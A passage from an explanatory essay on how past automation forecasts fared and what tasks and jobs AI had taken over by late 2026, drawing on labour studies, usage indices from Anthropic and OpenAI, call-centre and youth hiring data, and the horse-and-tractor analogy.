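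The 2016 question differs slightly from what happened. It asked for an AI that routinely chose its own theorems and proved them without help, whereas Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis". A question from the 2023 survey fits better. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 researchers about solving long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that include the Riemann hypothesis. The researchers expected that to take 27 years, but it took three.

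The truck-driving forecast was for 2027, so it has not yet missed. It also concerned when a machine could do the job better and more cheaply than a person, whether or not anyone used it, so the 2.24 million people who drove heavy trucks in the United States in 2024 do not show that the forecast was wrong. The researchers did get the ranking wrong.

Experts at the 2013 Oxford workshop had made the same mistake. They labelled taxi drivers, bus drivers and couriers as automatable and physicists as safe, and the model trained on their labels gave mathematicians a probability of automation below 5 per cent. In the 2023 survey, some of the researchers named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Computer and mathematical work was the most common category of answer, and many of those who answered did such work themselves.

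One likely reason for the wrong order is that the researchers judged how hard an activity was by how much training a person needs for it. Most adults can learn to drive, and very few can prove a new theorem. But a computer can check a proof in Lean, so a machine can fail and try again with little harm, while a truck that fails on a motorway may kill someone. Folding laundry also takes people little training. In 2016 the researchers expected a robot to match a clothing shop's staff at it in about six years, but those who answered in 2023 still placed it in the future.

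The dates deserve less weight than the ranking, because small changes in the questions' wording moved them by decades. In 2016 the researchers surveyed expected machines to be better and cheaper at every task in 45 years, but when asked about every occupation they said 122 years. Grace and colleagues call the two questions logically similar. In the 2023 survey the answers were still about 70 years apart, at 2047 and 2116.

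### Forecasts that came true

Some forecasts correctly predicted both that a machine would take over a task and that the workers doing it would lose their jobs. Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone exchange in 1891 to replace the operators who connected calls by hand. Telephone operation was then becoming one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the American telephone network, city by city, and eliminated most operators' jobs in the places it converted. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross found that women who reached working age afterwards were just as likely to find jobs, many of them as secretaries or in restaurants. But ten years after losing their jobs, the displaced operators were more likely than similar women to be in lower-paid work or to have no job.

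Tractors replaced most of the horses and mules on American farms, whose numbers fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. The change was slow at first because early tractors could plough but could not weed between rows of growing maize. Farmers who needed horses for weeding had to feed them all year, so they might as well plough with them too. From the mid-1920s, manufacturers sold tractors that could do both jobs, and farmers no longer had a reason to keep their horses.

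Routine office work is the third forecasting success, and forecasts about it go back to Simon. It barely grew between 2013 and 2018, while other work grew by more than a tenth. In the Chicago figures for 2019 to 2024, the number of switchboard operators fell by 47 per cent, statistical assistants by 40 per cent, proofreaders by 33 per cent and brokerage clerks by 16 per cent. The number of telephone operators, already small, fell by another 17 per cent.

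In all three cases the machine came to do nearly everything the worker had been there to do. A caller who dialled a local number needed no operator, so even an enormous increase in calls could not bring the jobs back. Bank tellers and radiologists, by contrast, kept tasks that the machine could not do. The machine's owner also kept the savings. AT&T stopped paying operators and the farmer stopped buying oats, and neither needed a customer, an insurer or a regulator to accept the change. It was also easy to see whether the machine had worked, because a call either went through or did not.

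These successes were selected, just as the famous failures were, so forecasts that missed may share the same features. Power looms also took over nearly all the work of weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of factory weavers grew. A forecast can also be right about the activity and wrong about the date. Strowger's patent was nearly thirty years old when AT&T began to convert its network on a large scale, and the company did not finish until the 1970s.

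Automation rarely replaces an occupation completely. Of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, Bessen found only one, the lift operator, that had since disappeared mainly because of automation. A forecaster who predicted in 1950 that machines would eliminate none of them would have been wrong about only one, but would have given farm workers and telephone operators no warning that their numbers were about to collapse.

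## Which tasks AI has taken over so far

Whole occupations seldom disappear, and ChatGPT, the first AI chatbot with a mass audience, came out only in November 2022, so anyone asking what AI had replaced by December 2026 has to look at smaller changes. AI companies can see what people ask their products to do, while payrolls, freelance sites and online forums show which activities have become rarer since those products arrived. These two kinds of evidence are easily confused. Someone who gets a recipe from a chatbot has used AI but has not put a cook out of work, and a call centre may close because its largest client went bankrupt, not because of AI.

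### How Anthropic classifies conversations

The Economic Index, which Anthropic launched in February 2025, is one of the most detailed public accounts of AI use (Anthropic, 2025). For each edition, the company samples conversations (a million for the March 2026 edition), anonymizes them and has Claude answer a fixed set of questions about each one. The answers, which Anthropic (2026) calls "primitives", record, among other things, whether the conversation was for work, coursework or personal purposes, how much freedom the user gave the AI, and whether Claude succeeded. Claude also matches conversations to tasks in the O\*NET database.

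Another label describes how the person and the AI worked together. In a *directive* conversation, the user hands over a whole task, such as translating a document. In a *feedback loop*, the user hands over the task and comes back with corrections, for example to make an email more casual. Anthropic counts both as automation and the other three types as augmentation. In *task iteration*, the user and Claude develop something together. In *validation*, Claude gives feedback on the user's own work. In *learning*, the user wants to understand something.

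The labels "automation" and "augmentation" don't measure effects on jobs. Having Claude translate a menu for a traveller counts as automation, even though no translator loses a fee. A shop owner's hour spent improving an advertisement with Claude counts as augmentation, but the owner may have stopped paying a copywriter.

The match with O\*NET has a similar weakness. Anthropic values each task at the average hourly wage of the people who do it for a living. *Learning curves*, the March edition (Anthropic, 2026), reports that the average value of a task in Claude's chat service fell from $49.30 to $47.90 between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because people asked more simple questions about sports results and the weather. Looking up a score at home is therefore counted as a small part of some occupation's work.

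### What people ask Claude and ChatGPT to do

In the latest edition of its index, from June 2026, Anthropic also labels what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output, at 17 per cent of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15 per cent and guidance at 11 per cent. Grouped more broadly, about a third of conversations produced an explanation, advice or something similar, another third a written document, and a sixth code or other technical work. These figures cover the chat service and Cowork, an agent for office work, but not Claude Code, the company's programming agent.

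About 35 per cent of this use is personal on weekdays, and just under 50 per cent at weekends. People ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at six in the evening as on average, and they ask more medical questions and seek more emotional support at weekends. In the March edition, personal use had risen from 35 to 42 per cent of chat conversations in three months while coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent, partly because many students were on holiday. Work made up the remaining 46 per cent both times.

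OpenAI published a similar study of ChatGPT in September 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified messages from consumer accounts and found that the share unrelated to work had grown from 53 per cent in June 2024 to 73 per cent a year later. Practical guidance, writing and looking for information accounted for nearly 80 per cent of use, and programming for only 4 per cent. Writing was the most common work task, at about 40 per cent of work messages, but about two-thirds of all writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or criticise text the user supplied. The two companies' percentages are not directly comparable, because OpenAI counted messages where Anthropic counts conversations, and Claude has many more programmers among its users. OpenAI's study also left out companies' own accounts, so it understates work use. Still, both companies found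 far more private use than a forecaster who thinks only about jobs would expect.

How much people delegate depends on the product. Anthropic classed just over half of conversations in Claude's chat service as augmentation in the January 2026 edition, and slightly more in March. Businesses can also connect their own software to Claude through its API (application programming interface), so that nobody types a request. In September 2025, 77 per cent of that use followed automation patterns, according to Claims Journal (2025). By February 2026 the automated share had fallen sharply, so delegation has not grown steadily even there.

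In the June edition, the median conversation in which people write a blog post using the chat service or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for the same task contains a single human prompt. Anthropic rates the AI's freedom to decide on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions average 0.37 points higher. About two-thirds of that difference arises because people delegate more of the same kind of task, and a gap remains when the two products run the same model. How far people let AI do a task alone thus depends partly on the tool and on habit, which a forecaster who tests only the model will miss.

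AI could do many tasks that people rarely give it. Anthropic compares theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could do, with observed exposure, the share that people already do with Claude. By February 2026, in 49 per cent of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, and that figure had hardly changed in three months. In a spring 2026 Anthropic survey, about 9,700 users estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. Their estimates generally fell between observed and theoretical exposure. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

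About 30 per cent of those users were in computing and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 per cent of employed Americans, and observed exposure leaves out what people do with other companies' AI. The gap is probably still real. City AM's *Anthropic* describes earlier research in which the company expected the gap to last for years, because firms face legal limits, have to fit AI into their existing systems and need people to oversee it.

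Both companies are reporting on their own products, using records that outsiders cannot inspect. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Anthropic also has reasons to reassure the public about jobs, so it is hard to say which way any bias would run. Another concern is that Anthropic's own model assigns the labels in its data. The figures are more useful for estimating the rough mix of uses than for showing what those uses replaced.

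### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

Some work done with AI replaces nothing, because it would not have happened without AI. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been worth doing without it. Their examples include extra experiments, nice-to-have data dashboards and tedious documentation. They used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, so by their own estimates about 16 per cent of everything they did (0.27 × 0.59) replaced no one's work.

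These are guesses by people whose employer sells the product, and programmers in the trial described earlier thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. The company's usage records are a narrower check. About 8.6 per cent of Claude Code tasks fixed small annoyances that the engineers would normally have left alone.

This also happens outside the AI industry. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, describes a quality inspector at a chemical plant who had never programmed but built a tool to monitor filtration rates. He or she learned from Claude that the language was called Python. A former airport operations manager built software to track vehicles. Their employers would probably not have hired a programmer for either job.

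A start-up in the same account is harder to classify. It estimated that without AI it would need four times as many employees, but it never hired those people, so they won't appear in payroll records as lost jobs. Without AI, the company might also have stayed small or never started. When AI makes a new product cheap enough to make, there is no earlier workforce to compare with.

### Call centres

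Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast that AI would leave customer support "totally gone". The widest count of the jobs at stake comes from *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data. Revelio estimates how many people work in call centres worldwide at the end of each quarter. Its latest estimate was 5.3 per cent below the peak of December 2023. The latest eight quarters were the only ones of the 70 since 2009 in which the number was lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

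Revelio's comparison with other jobs is more informative than the total. In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to grow in step with other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT's launch, call centre employment stalled or fell while the other work kept growing. A general slump would have slowed both, so the cause is more likely specific to call centres.

AI may not be the only cause. Customers can also solve problems on a website without phoning, just as bank customers stopped coming to the counter. TP (formerly Teleperformance), one of the largest call-centre operators, expects to save €150 million to €170 million a year from a programme that combines AI with ordinary cost-cutting, so the two may not be separable even in the company's own accounts. In Jamaica, outsourcing employment fell by a third in two years, to about 40,000 jobs. The head of the industry association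 blamed low productivity, a hurricane and a shortage of workers, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *20,000 outsourcing jobs lost, but AI not to blame, say experts* (2026). The industry sells human labour, though, so it has a reason to play down AI.

The Philippines, a centre of the trade, has not followed the forecast so far. Its industry association counted 1.68 million full-time employees in 2026, about 4 per cent more than before, according to *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). But export revenue there has kept rising while job growth has slowed, according to *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026). The labour formula would predict this when demand is still growing but each call needs less human time.

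AI may even have sent some calls to the Philippines. The decline Revelio found began in high-income countries. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks better translation makes it easier to trade labour across borders, and cites research showing that an early AI translation feature on eBay raised exports by 17.5 per cent. If that is right, an American agent's job can go to a foreign worker who uses AI, and anyone counting only American jobs would attribute the loss to AI itself.

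The jobs lost so far are a small fraction of the total, but the workers who leave do not do well. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, only 10.8 per cent of those who changed jobs moved into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay was 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

### Workers aged 22 to 25

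In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the closest test so far. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers, to follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 million to 5 million employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed they are to AI, using scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and compares workers of the same age across groups.

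Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment in the exposed groups had grown at the same rate, 100 workers would have become 110. Instead they became 89, which is 19 per cent fewer. The widely quoted 19 per cent is therefore the gap between the exposed groups and the others, not the share of jobs lost, and about half of it comes from growth in the other groups. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025.

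Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the economy. Employment rose by 6 per cent in the whole sample and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group. The losses among young people were concentrated in occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI, according to Anthropic's index. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suspect that AI is good at the written knowledge that graduates learn, and worse at what older colleagues learned by practice.

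The age pattern could also have a simpler cause. Workers age out of the 22-to-25 group within four years, so the group shrinks quickly if firms stop recruiting, while older groups depend much less on new recruits. A hiring freeze at every age would therefore reduce employment first among the youngest workers, even if AI could do their seniors' work equally well.

Other common explanations for the employment gap for young workers are higher interest rates, the end of the hiring boom at technology firms, and remote work, which makes jobs easier to move abroad. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they acknowledge several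 weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The sample also leans towards large firms and occupations exposed to AI. They call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap.

French data show a similar change in hiring but no fall in total employment. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Press accounts put the fall at 28 per cent for junior office jobs (Journal du Net, *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA*, 2026) and at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29 (Le Monde Informatique, *IA générative*). But fewer contracts ended as well, and firms that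 used AI intensively had much the same total employment as other firms, according to the Banque de France. Hiring may therefore have fallen partly because fewer workers left, leaving firms with fewer vacancies to fill. Journal du Net notes that the jobs easiest to automate are those that people can do from home, which makes the effects of AI and remote work hard to separate.

Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring substantially, the news site Head Topics reported in November 2026 in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline". Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the job market for young workers was weak in general.

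Employers' accounts show how jobs can shrink without layoffs. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. According to Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the cuts in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Neely notes that because Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, the results are an indication rather than a full count. One firm decided it could manage without junior analysts because its executives could now use AI to query the company's databases themselves. The analysts' work passed to the firm's highest-paid people, much as managers took over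 typing in the 1980s.

Huxiu reports that nine of the 58 companies also cut outside contracts for software, customer support or legal work. The people who lose that work are employed by other firms or work for themselves, so a study of the firms that adopt AI would not include them.

### Freelancers, translators and a programmers' forum

Freelance sites make such losses easier to see because clients post each piece of work separately. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared posts on a large freelance site before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Within eight months, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21 per cent relative to posts for work that depends more on manual skills. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed individual freelancers on Upwork. Those in the most affected occupations, such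 as proofreading and copy-editing, won 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less than other freelancers.

The comparison groups in these studies account for a general slump in freelancing after the pandemic, but not for changes that affected only writing, such as smaller advertising budgets. A missing job post also does not prove that a machine wrote the text, because the client may have given the job to an employee who now writes faster with AI. The results date from the first year of ChatGPT, and later models can do much more.

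Machine translation is much older than chatbots, and much of the displacement of translators happened before ChatGPT. The number of translators in the United States fell by 9 per cent between 2019 and 2024, according to the Chicago Fed figures given earlier. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Frey, of the 47 per cent forecast, and Llanos-Paredes studied local differences in the use of Google Translate. Translators' employment grew more slowly in places where people used it more, and they estimate that about 28,000 more translation jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without it. Areas that take up Google Translate quickly may differ in other ways that affect translators, but the effect is plausible because the program does the central task of the job.

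Programmers used to take their questions to Stack Overflow, a public forum where volunteers answer. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) found that activity there fell 25 per cent relative to comparable forums within six months of ChatGPT's release. The comparison forums were similar ones in Russian and Chinese, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Stack Overflow had been losing questions for years, and some users complained of strict moderators, but neither fact explains why a gap with comparable forums opened suddenly just after the release.

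This is among the clearest cases of AI replacing an activity. A forecast based on a list of occupations could not have included it, because no one was employed to ask or answer questions.

### Who writes the code

In March 2025 Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described by Infobae ("Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...", October 2026). That was a year after the forecast period ended, and Anthropic is one of the firms that use AI most.

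The filing also reports that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 90 per cent of that code, engineers would still be writing more than 4.5 times as much as they did in 2024. They would be writing less only if Claude's share were above about 98 per cent. The two figures may not count code in the same way, and Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review instead of writing line by line. But a share of 90 per cent does not mean that Claude took over nine-tenths of what the engineers used to do, because nearly all of today's code is additional, and no company would have paid people to write that much by hand.

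The engineers' work has moved to the steps that AI does not do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude agents at the company worked six hours for each hour worked by an employee in August 2026. Human attention became the bottleneck. In Claude sessions, agents spent 80 per cent of the elapsed time waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The share of employees' interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent.

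The junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27 per cent in early 2025 to 9 per cent later, and the junior share of its technical staff fell from 21 to 14 per cent, while the company grew to more than 3,500 employees. The number of juniors hired fell less steeply than their share if technical hiring grew. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind Anthropic's report and its framing, since the company was then close to a possible stock-market listing. Investors might like to hear that a company needs few people. A fast-growing firm that many experienced engineers want to join might also hire fewer beginners without AI.

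### Research that AI cannot yet finish

Researchers use AI heavily for data analysis. It made up 33.7 per cent of the 207,049 research-linked Claude sessions that Anthropic examined, compared with an estimated 27.6 per cent of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (November 2026). Scientists in a survey ranked having ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysing it.

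In "How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?" (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could finish whole pieces of its own work. Staff graded six recent models' output by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

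Epoch's staff set and marked the tasks themselves, and a research group may be stricter about its own reports than most customers would be. Still, the result is consistent with how AI has been used in coding. Programmers can run a program to see whether it fails, and in 2025 Anthropic's engineers told the company that they delegated work they could easily check. A research report can't be tested that way. Anthropic's figure also includes code that engineers directed and accepted, while Epoch judged complete pieces of work. A model can therefore write nine-tenths of a company's code and still fail to complete a researcher's assignment to an employee's standard.

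The table compares these findings with what people forecast. Evidence counts as strong if a comparison rules out the most obvious alternative cause, or if the AI use itself is documented.

| Forecast target | What AI took over by late 2026 | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support jobs, "totally gone" (Altman) | Probably some routine enquiries; jobs worldwide are 5.3 per cent below their peak | Moderate: other office work kept growing, but offshoring and self-service also matter |
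| Half of entry-level office jobs by 2030 at the latest (Amodei) | Possibly some hiring of young people in exposed jobs; few layoffs | Moderate for less hiring in the United States and France, weak for AI as the cause; Canada points the other way |
| Freelance writing | Some small commissions | Strong for the first year of ChatGPT, thin since then |
| Translation | Much routine text | Moderate: slower job growth, largely from older machine translation |
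| 90 per cent of code by September 2025 (Amodei) | Over 90 per cent of code at Anthropic in September 2026, most of it additional | Strong for that company's output, weak for displaced programmers |
| Computer and mathematical work, among the last to go (some AI researchers, 2023) | Code and data analysis, but no whole research task to Epoch's standard | Strong for use; Epoch's test covers one employer |
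| Questions on programmers' forums, which no occupational forecast covered | Many of the questions | Strong: comparable forums did not fall in the same way |
| Recipes, advice and other private questions, also outside such forecasts | A large share of all chatbot use | Strong for use; no evidence of lost jobs |

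## Does the historical record apply to AI?

Most of the machines that replaced or failed to replace workers in the past did one kind of work, while AI does many. People who doubt that AI will replace whole roles still rely on the old cases, in an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Past technologies took over tasks but left most jobs in place.
2. The jobs survived because machines could not do every step, because cheaper output raised demand, and because new tasks appeared for people to do.
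3. AI meets the same conditions.
4. So forecasts that AI will replace whole roles will usually miss.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The two premises about the past are largely true, though less reassuring than they seem, but the premise about AI is much harder to defend.

### Surviving jobs and lost ones

Automation has seldom ended a whole occupation, but some occupations, such as farm work, survived while losing most of their workers. The record is therefore better evidence that people will keep finding some kind of work than that any particular role will last, but the argument draws a conclusion about roles.

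Displaced workers do not always find other work nearby. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that one more industrial robot per thousand workers cut wages by 0.42 per cent and the share of the local population in work by 0.2 percentage points, or 200 people in a district of 100,000.

### New tasks and who does them

Bottlenecks and growing demand kept bank tellers employed for thirty years. New tasks also protect jobs, an effect Acemoglu and Restrepo call reinstatement. Reinstatement offsets displacement when people have the advantage over machines in the new tasks.

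Suppose an economy has 100 equally valuable tasks and people do 60 of them, so labour receives 60 per cent of the value produced. Machines then take over 12 of those tasks, and labour's share falls to 48 per cent. If 30 new tasks appear and people do all of them, people do 78 of the 130 tasks and labour's share returns to 60 per cent.

New work has been plentiful in the past, but it has appeared unevenly. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that about 60 per cent of American employment in 2018 was in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Titles added in the 1980s accounted for 3.8 per cent of labour in 1990, while those added in the 1990s accounted for 11.4 per cent in 2000, though changes in how officials updated the list of titles may explain part of the difference. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that employment grew more slowly in the three decades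 before 2019 partly because machines took over tasks faster and the creation of new tasks for workers slowed. New tasks may not appear as fast as machines take over the old ones.

A general system may also do the new tasks. A power loom could not keep the accounts of a growing cotton mill, so a clerk got that job. An AI that writes a program can also test it, write the manual and answer customers' questions. Acemoglu and Restrepo define new tasks as ones in which people have the advantage, so in their model new tasks always raise labour's share. If machines did all 30 new tasks in the example, people would have 48 out of 130, or 37 per cent. If people and machines split them evenly, labour's share would stay at about 48 per cent. New tasks raise labour's share only if people do a larger share of them than of the old ones.

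*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) lists 17 occupations in which AI agents are expected to create work for people, such as AI workflow designer and clinical AI supervisor. Several consist of directing or checking AI, which a better AI might do. Based on earlier automation, the paper assumes that reinstatement, the creation of new work for people, will offset 50 to 80 per cent of the losses. Such assumptions greatly affect forecasts. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour ends up with about 40 per cent of income if there is no reinstatement and about 60 per cent if new tasks keep pace.

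### The horse comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief thought machines might replace workers as tractors had replaced farm horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), an article based on testimony to Congress, he warned against taking comfort from rising output per worker. As tractors spread, the harvest per horse rose every year, so horses appeared to be growing more productive while farmers were getting rid of them. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the horse's had on the farm.

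Leontief also feared that unemployment would keep rising from one business cycle to the next. US unemployment passed 10 per cent in 1982 but had fallen to 5.5 per cent or lower by the late 1980s. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) concludes that Leontief was wrong about unemployment but right to worry about inequality.

Most economists have since dismissed the comparison of workers with horses. An online essay, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, defends it on the grounds that horses long had the same protections as workers. From about 1750, English canals let one horse tow 50 times what it could pull on a road. Some observers expected canals to need far fewer horses, but the traffic grew. Railways then replaced horses on long hauls but created short hauls for them. By 1900 horses had been central to the English economy for six centuries, and every prediction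 of their end had been wrong. A 1915 tractor sales booklet still assured farmers that "some horses will always have to be kept". By 1960 the number of horses in the United States was 85 per cent below its peak.

Economists often reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning a task at which they are least bad relative to the machine. The essay shows that this did not save the horse, because comparative advantage determines what a horse should do if the farmer keeps it, but not whether it is worth keeping. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5. A farmer who owns both should therefore have the horse plough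 an acre, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. If hauling pays 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse earns the farmer 50 cents a day. If its keep costs 60 cents a day, the farmer will sell it.

Cheaper hay did not keep horses in work either. Its price fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but the costs of stabling and the farmer's time probably did not. Workers face a similar risk if AI makes many goods cheap but housing stays expensive.

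The comparison between workers and horses has limits, some of which Leontief pointed out. People "can reason, and in our democratic society they can vote", so they can tax the owners of machines or shorten the working week. They can also own machines. Leontief described an Iowa farming family that earned little more from its labour than it had fifty years earlier but lived far better because it owned its equipment. Conversable Economist notes that most of that family's neighbours had left farming by then. People also want some services from other people, whereas the work left for horses is mostly racing and pony rides.

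These limits mainly affect who benefits when a machine does a worker's tasks. None of them prevents the machine from doing those tasks. The horse's history shows that bottlenecks, growing demand and new tasks can protect a kind of labour for centuries and then stop protecting it once one machine can do nearly everything that labour was used for, though it doesn't show that AI will do to workers what the tractor did to horses.

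### Organisations as the brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the main current case for continuity between AI and earlier technologies. They expect AI to transform society and keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. Two of them set out an earlier version of this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, in which even electricity and the internet count as "normal" technologies.

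Kapoor and colleagues criticise both the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that today's institutions are fixed. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Many sceptics end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask how trials could be made faster.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

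Counting from the first usable product of each, AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as the internet did and more than twice as fast as personal computers did. By October 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, 24 per cent of American businesses with employees used AI in some part of their work, according to Esposito and Zhang. By the second quarter of 2026, 45 per cent of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs.

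Slow organisations mostly delay a change. Factories took decades to replace steam engines with electric motors, but nearly all eventually did. If AI can eventually do nearly all of a role, a slow employer gives its workers more time but not a permanent job. And if reformers such as Kapoor and colleagues succeed in removing the bottlenecks, workers will have less time.

### Forecasts of AI that were too low

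The argument from history also depends on what AI will be unable to do, and forecasters have been bad at predicting that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, the people with the best records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and only slightly.

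| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by the hours a person needs | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
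| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Researchers were slow to correct their forecasts. In 2023, they forecast that AI would solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2050. In December 2024, according to Todd, the median answer in a survey of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054. Todd says AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, less than two years after that survey.

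Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI could well arrive by 2030, so has some stake in the result, though the article also includes Todd's forecasts among the misses. Test scores also rise faster than usefulness at work, as Epoch AI found when it graded models on its own projects.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has changed its dates several times. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all office work would arrive before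 2028.

Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly because METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. They published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions. The same group has also erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their 2025 scenario, which they later raised to about 75 per cent.

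### Two errors that can occur together

Underrating what AI can do is a different mistake from wrongly predicting what it will replace. Most of the forecasters Todd scored underrated what AI can do, but they correctly expected that it would not have a large effect on employment or economic output by now.

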